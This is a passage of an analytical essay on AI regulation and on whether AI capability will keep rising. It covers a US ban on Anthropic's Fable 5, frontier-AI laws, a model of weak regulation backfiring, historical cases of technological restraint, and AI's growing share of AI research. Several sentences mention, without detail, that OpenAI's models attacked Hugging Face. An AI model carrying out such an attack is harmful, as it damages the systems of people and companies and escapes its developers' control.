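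Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the ban on 30 June. The new classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often, which made the model somewhat less useful to customers.

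The government also asked OpenAI to show GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners before releasing it more widely. OpenAI agreed but said it did not want this to become the normal procedure (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the ban raised questions about whether export controls can legally be used this way.

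Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. TNW observes that Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause across the industry, but the government imposed an uncoordinated one. The ban was crude, like the 1973 ban on supersonic flight. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and had to negotiate an end to the ban.

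### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have written laws for the developers of the most capable models. Each law treats the amount of computation used in training as a rough sign of capability.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation above which the strictest duties can apply | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
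| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, secure it against theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report serious incidents | Similar to California's |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Depends on its severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
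| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California's main requirements apply only to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must explain in a framework how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but they decide how much risk is acceptable. They can also weaken the framework if they publish the change and their reasons. Anthropic's decision in February would therefore not in itself break such a law.

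The EU comes closer to limiting capability. Its regulators can order a developer to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which says they should go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Developers again set much of the standard for acceptable risk themselves.

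The EU also has rules for *high-risk systems*, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. These rules concern how a system is used, whatever its capability. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The duties in the table stayed in force.

### Whether any rule has changed what developers build

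At least two government measures have changed a product. The American ban led Anthropic to train the new classifier. European rules led it to add a *watermark* to text from models released after 2 August 2026. The watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that shows whether Claude probably wrote the text, and Anthropic says it has no practical effect on quality. Neither measure stopped Anthropic from training a more capable model.

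The laws on serious risks are harder to assess because developers had already adopted many of the same practices. GovAI notes that company policies such as Anthropic's were a foundation for the laws in all three places. Similarly, most new airliners met the fuel-efficiency standard before it fully applied. Such a rule can still stop companies from getting worse. OpenAI was following its own policy when it held Astra back to strengthen its safeguards, but in California a large developer that ignores its published policy now risks a fine. The fine is small for such a company, and OpenAI would probably have acted after the Hugging Face attack anyway.

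Abiri argues that rules need not slow innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The evidence on American fuel-economy standards was more mixed, but they did give engineers a numerical target. AI laws don't yet have such a target, partly because there is no agreed way to measure the risk of a catastrophe.

### How a weak rule can reduce safety

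A safety rule that is too weak can be worse than no rule if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI model and an adapter, a second company that turns it into a product such as a medical assistant. The developer first brings the model to a safety level *b₀*, the adapter then raises that level to *b₁*, and the two share the revenue.

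In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, because customers pay more for a safer product. The cost of each company's safety work is the square of the amount it adds, so each extra step costs more than the last. If the companies share revenue equally, their profits are:

Developer: b₁ ÷ 2 − b₀²

Adapter: b₁ ÷ 2 − (b₁ − b₀)²

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, the point where a little more work would cost as much as it earned. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

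If a regulator requires the adapter's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds, the developer can stop all its safety work, knowing that the adapter must make up the difference. The adapter then raises the level from 0 to 0.49 by itself and stops there, because going further would cost more than it earned. The adapter barely makes a profit, while the developer earns more than before. The table shows the results for several rules, calculated from the formulas.

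| Rule | Added by developer | Added by adapter | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and adapter 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the developer and the adapter split revenue equally, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Below 0.375 the rule has no effect, because the developer would lose too much revenue by leaving the work to the adapter. Above 0.5 the rule makes the product safer. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak rule on the adapter will make the product less safe no matter how the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

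The last row shows why companies might ask for regulation. Both companies earn more if both do extra safety work, but without a rule, each would do less than it had promised once the other had committed. A rule that binds both makes the promises reliable. This may be one reason Anthropic wants safety rules that apply equally to all leading developers, though a company can also favour rules because they burden its smaller competitors.

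Among other simplifications, the model assumes that customers pay for safety, which is doubtful when the risk falls on other people. It also assumes that an adapter can fix whatever the developer neglected. A company that builds a medical assistant can check the assistant's advice on medicines, but it cannot easily remove information about how to make a virus from the underlying AI model. This is another reason to put duties on the developer.

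Europe postponed duties that fall mainly on particular uses of AI but kept those on developers, so the delay does not create the conditions under which regulation backfires. In a numerical example with three companies that adapt a developer's model, Laufer and colleagues find that regulating only the developer slightly improves the safety of all three products. A country would run a greater risk of its rules backfiring if it regulated only the use of AI in hospitals or banks and set the standard below what companies already achieved.

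### What the public wants

Most Americans say they would accept slower AI development in return for safety. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, 80 per cent of respondents preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

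In a survey for the Future of Life Institute later that year, 64 per cent of respondents thought that AI exceeding human abilities should not be developed until it was proved safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it developed as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and many people will agree that something dangerous should be proved safe first. Gallup's question is more informative because it mentions a trade-off, although not how large it would be. Its respondents did not have to give up a better medical treatment or pay more for a product, and people asked about imaginary supersonic flights also seemed to overstate what they would pay.

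In the American elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but mainly on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Transformer also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well. These results may be weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and a group's record depends partly on which party's candidates it backed. The results could still influence politicians, who may now fear the industry's money less. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely in the new Congress, but President Trump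 would have to sign it.

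## Which historical cases help to predict AI development

Americans who tell pollsters they would accept slower AI development assume that somebody could slow it. People who think this is possible often cite nuclear power, and people who disagree often cite nuclear weapons. Neither example is much use without a reason to think it resembles AI, or some idea of how many other cases turned out differently.

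### How people choose their cases

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, lists more than twenty technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The Soviet Union cancelled an early form of the internet. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

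Maas thinks such cases are easy to miss because weapons that were never built are less well known than those that were. When a government abandons a technology, people often assume afterwards that it could never have worked.

Known historical cases can give a misleading picture of how often governments give up dangerous technologies. Suppose governments considered 100 such technologies, built 40 and dropped 60. If historians have heard of all 40 but only 10 of the 60, they will conclude that governments dropped 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent, when the true figure is 60 per cent. But if 45 of the 60 would never have worked, governments gave up only 15 of 55 workable technologies, or 27 per cent.

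Maas's own list probably includes many projects that would not have worked or been worth the money. He acknowledges that governments sometimes stopped a project because it looked unworkable or too expensive, or because officials were fighting one another. They seem to have stopped because of risk, treaties or public pressure in only a few cases. A project that ended because of its cost was a stall, which is weak evidence that a government would give up something that works.

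AI Impacts, a research organisation, applied a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three:

- **Geoengineering** means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from scientists and campaigners has stopped even small experiments.
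- **Nuclear power** could have saved money and lives in countries that banned or restricted it.
- **Challenge trials** test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers. They might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but researchers ran the first one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a colleague of Heninger's describes what the cases have in common. Social disapproval is most effective when regulators can enforce it. Regulators tend to be cautious because they take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but rarely if they reject something useful. A few prestigious scientists can also strongly influence a young field. After the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than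 twentyfold in two years.

The author's main doubt about the covid vaccine case is whether companies could have captured much of the value. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer might have gained little, because it could sell many of the same doses two months later. So the incentive that companies and governments resisted could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI developers sell directly to the people who benefit from their product, so they probably have more to lose by holding back.

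The estimates are also rough. The article says that restricting nuclear power sometimes costs a country tens of billions of dollars a year, while AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion. AI Impacts looked for examples of restraint and did not compare them with technologies that went ahead despite similar worries, so its cases show that restraint is possible but not how often it happens.

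### Why redirection and restraint lead to different forecasts

If the most capable AI models stopped improving for two years because buyers preferred cheaper ones, developers would spend that time on price and reliability. Nobody would need to police them, and capability would rise again when buyers found a use for it. If a law stopped the improvement instead, some developers would still want to train stronger models. Inspectors would have to watch data centres, and some of the work might move abroad.

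Capability could also jump when the law lapsed, because chipmakers would probably keep improving their chips in the meantime. If they doubled the computation that a dollar buys, a developer could start a training run twice as large for the same money once the pause ended. Reactor builders lost experience when orders stopped, but AI developers would still be running and refining their existing models, so a pause would probably set them back less.

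Airliners, cars and phones are evidence of what happens when buyers choose between attributes. Abandoned weapons programmes are better evidence of whether governments can give up something they want. Concorde is a poor precedent for a ban on powerful AI, because fuel and development costs would probably have kept supersonic airliners rare even without a law against them.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

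Katja Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection that killed about 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, when he noticed that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back. Penicillin is less relevant to AI, because AI already has customers and investors.

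Grace also disputes the idea that rivals must race. In one of her examples, two sides each choose whether to build a powerful AI. A side loses 1 by building, and if it builds alone, it takes 10 from the other. But if either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both lose 10 and neither gains anything. The table shows what one side can expect.

| | Other side holds back | Other side builds |
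|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so both can hold back if each trusts the other to do so. More generally, if the chance of disaster is p, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, and building when the other side also builds is worth −1 − 10p. With these payoffs, a side should always build if p is below 45 per cent and never build if it is above 90 per cent.

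The numbers are invented, but they show why rivals' beliefs about the danger matter. A government that thinks the danger is small will build regardless of what its rival does. Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump said critics of AI were warning of things that would not happen and that "whoever wins AI wins".

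Heninger thinks a long halt to AI would be less dramatic than people imagine. No reactor ordered in the United States after 1978 was completed until 2023, yet the economy kept growing. Someone who learned of this gap in advance might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. He also argues that rules in one leading country can hold back a whole industry, because research depends on a few clusters of skilled people and investors that rarely move abroad. Russia and China approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective.

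His nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because American demand for new reactors was already falling and other countries continued to build them. Chinese AI developers are also close behind American ones, so they would not have to start from nothing if American research stopped.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society slowly even if its capability rises quickly, because developers have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), clarifies this point, since some readers had thought they were predicting that capability would stall. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative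 AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now out of date, but they illustrate the difference between trying a technology and reorganising work around it.

Slow adoption could still redirect AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor saw GPT-5 as part of a shift from making models more capable to making products more useful. They pointed out that OpenAI had begun sending engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models. If developers earn more from this work than from better models, they will put more effort into it.

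In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They think AI has no such bottleneck and that rivals can match the best models within months. Rather than have governments hold capability back, they would make society better at withstanding attacks, for example by finding and fixing security flaws in hospitals and power grids. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, admires their account of AI's economic effects but doubts that ordinary policies can deal with its dangers.

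Heninger thinks advanced chips are a bottleneck that regulators could monitor, because only a few companies can make them and training a leading model takes so many. He may be right about training the next record-breaking model, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right that governments can't stop existing abilities from spreading. If so, governments would find it easier to delay a new capability than to contain it once several companies had it.

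### Reasons to expect capability to keep rising

An airliner's speed is useful for one thing, but AI capability is useful for many kinds of work. If better models stopped improving people's emails, they could still improve drug research or software. Demand for more capability would have to level off in all the valuable uses before developers lost their reason to keep increasing it.

This argument applies to the industry more than to each buyer. Many customers are content with models well below the best, and developers can sell them a cheap one. But developers also need enough demanding customers to pay for the expensive model, and so far they have had enough.

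Greater capability can also make AI cheaper and safer. Developers can use a strong model's answers to train a small one, and use agents to write more efficient software or look for security flaws. OpenAI hopes that automated research will produce more capable models, more affordable AI and better safety tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Faster aircraft did not help airlines that wanted lower fuel bills, but work on the most capable AI models may help buyers who want lower prices.

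Developers could use their existing models for the same purposes without making stronger ones. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that governments could ban research into more powerful AI and leave today's chatbots and medical tools in use, so most people would barely notice the ban.

Maas names several features that have helped people hold back technologies in the past, and AI mostly lacks them. Some abandoned technologies needed years of work before they could earn any money, and a single institution controlled them. AI has earned money at each stage, and several companies and countries are developing it. AI Impacts points out that a regulator would also find it hard to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine.

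### AI's part in AI research

AI now does some of the research that improves AI, whereas faster aircraft did not speed up aeronautics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

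In September Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company's model Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely on its own.

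These figures do not show how much faster AI is improving. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of its increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. People still supply most of the main ideas. The researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. Some said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

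The remaining human work can limit the gain. If AI does a share *a* of the work and makes it *s* times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by:

1 ÷ (1 − a + a/s)

According to Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster research can become. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent it would be 10 times as fast, and at 99 per cent 100 times, so the last few tasks that need a person matter a great deal. At Anthropic, people's review of code had already become a bottleneck by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

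Computing power is another limit, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that making researchers five times as fast would be enough, but doubts that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive.

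The disagreement greatly affects the forecast. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to a fixed power of researchers' speed. If it takes a fivefold increase in speed to double that rate, a fourfold increase makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. If it takes a fortyfold increase, as Anthropic's estimate would imply, a fourfold increase makes progress only 1.3 times as fast.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) concludes that a runaway acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as regulation. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near that point, but that view is harder to defend after the measurements of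 2026.

Developers could direct their research agents at cost or safety instead of capability, so automating research does not determine which attribute will improve. Between January and September 2026, the time OpenAI's researchers recorded working on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. At Anthropic, safety work received only about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development in a sample week in July. Some of the rest probably went towards making models cheaper.

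### How earlier forecasts turned out

In a November 2024 column that Taipei Times republished, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compared AI with aviation. Reports at the time suggested that making models larger was improving them less than before. Olson expected AI to follow an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. She pointed out that airliners had become safer and more efficient after their speed levelled off. A similar plateau in AI might shift attention from capability to safety, and give businesses and regulators time to catch up.

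The plateau did not come. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI's combined index of 37 benchmarks had started rising faster in early 2024, before the column appeared. Olson did mention that OpenAI's o1 improved its answers by spending longer on them, and reasoning models like o1 kept progress going, becoming much more capable over the next two years. One method may well have been levelling off, but developers found another, much as aircraft makers had moved from propellers to jets.

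Safety got more attention, but largely because AI had become more capable. OpenAI's safety work grew fastest after its models attacked Hugging Face. European regulators got more time, but only because lawmakers postponed some of the rules. Prices fell enormously while capability kept increasing. Olson was therefore right that other attributes would improve, but wrong that capability had to level off first. Cegłowski's 2014 comparison of computing with aviation failed in a similar way, because he did not foresee what AI would do with more computing power.

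Other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

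This record is a good reason to doubt claims that AI has already levelled off, but a weaker guide to when it will do so. In the 1950s, optimistic forecasts of aircraft speed might also have proved more accurate, shortly before airliners stopped getting faster. Eighteen months is also short compared with the decades over which aircraft and cars changed direction.

Forecasters can also be right about a technology's capabilities but wrong about its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted what AI would be like in 2026. They found his technical predictions remarkably accurate but his predictions about society mostly wrong, as Kokotajlo acknowledged.

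### Comparing the cases with AI

The table compares the main cases on six conditions that affected whether capability kept rising. "Easy to withdraw" means people can quickly take a product out of use if it proves harmful.

| Case | Next step costs much more | Demand levels off | Harm is visible | Time to learn from accidents | Strong rivalry | Easy to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
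| Supersonic flight over land | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Car power | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Slowly |
| Processor clock speed | Yes | Partly | No | Not relevant | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Slowly |
| Fighter speed | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Partly | Yes | Very little | Yes | No |
| **AI capability** | **Partly** | **For casual users** | **Partly** | **Little** | **Yes** | **Only some models** |

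Each advance in AI capability is expensive at first, but the price of that level of capability soon falls. Supersonic flight is different because Concorde's successors would still burn far more fuel than an ordinary airliner. Casual users may soon have all the AI capability they need, but firms continue to pay for more.

People can see some of the harm AI does, such as an attack on a company's computers, but flattery and bad advice are harder to notice. Researchers could study the same cars for years, but customers move to new AI models within months, so investigators have little time to learn from failures. AI Impacts adds that most past risks grew with the number of machines in use, while a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world.

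A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

The strength of the rivalry became clear in September 2026, when Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve AI capability more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). He wanted outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination between companies, and eventually international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. OpenAI's chief scientist had already asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

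The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta objected that companies already had strong reasons to make their models safe. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The following month Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The companies had accepted more scrutiny, which reduces their models' capability little, but they were still releasing stronger models.

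The next table sets out what would happen if AI followed each case, and what would count against that prediction.

| Case | Prediction for AI | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | Buyers choose cheaper models, and capability levels off | Firms keep moving to more capable models as prices fall |
| Supersonic flight over land | A crude ban lasts for decades | Governments quickly lift bans or replace them with measurable standards |
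| Car power | Buyers take most progress as capability, while rules add safety | Buyers keep the same capability and take most progress as lower prices |
| Processor clock speed | One method levels off, and developers find another | Larger models, longer reasoning and teams of agents all stop helping at once |
| Nuclear power | Accidents and tighter rules drive away customers, and builders lose experience | Spending and capability keep rising after a serious accident |
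| Fighter speed | Rivals keep spending, but on whatever helps them win | Close rivals all slow down for a year without an agreement |
| Nuclear weapons | Rivals limit only what they can check, and compete in other ways | Rivals keep to a limit that they cannot check |

Several of these observations can already be made. Firms have kept buying more capable models as prices fell, which for now supports the comparison with cars over the one with airliners. The American ban on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, whereas the FAA's ban on supersonic flight lasted decades. The government might have kept the Fable 5 ban longer if, as with supersonic flight, nobody had known how to fix the problem.

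The comparison with cars also fits what Amodei proposed in June, before he called for a slowdown. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed that developers put their most capable models through tests like those the FAA requires. Such tests made aircraft safer without limiting their speed. They would suit AI less well if new models arrived faster than regulators could learn how earlier ones failed.

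It is too early to judge whether nuclear power is a good guide to AI. OpenAI paused some of its training for only a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody died in that attack, and a deadly failure could provoke a much stronger response. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island did not kill anyone directly either, yet it helped turn the public against nuclear power. But American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by then, whereas AI companies still have customers who want more.
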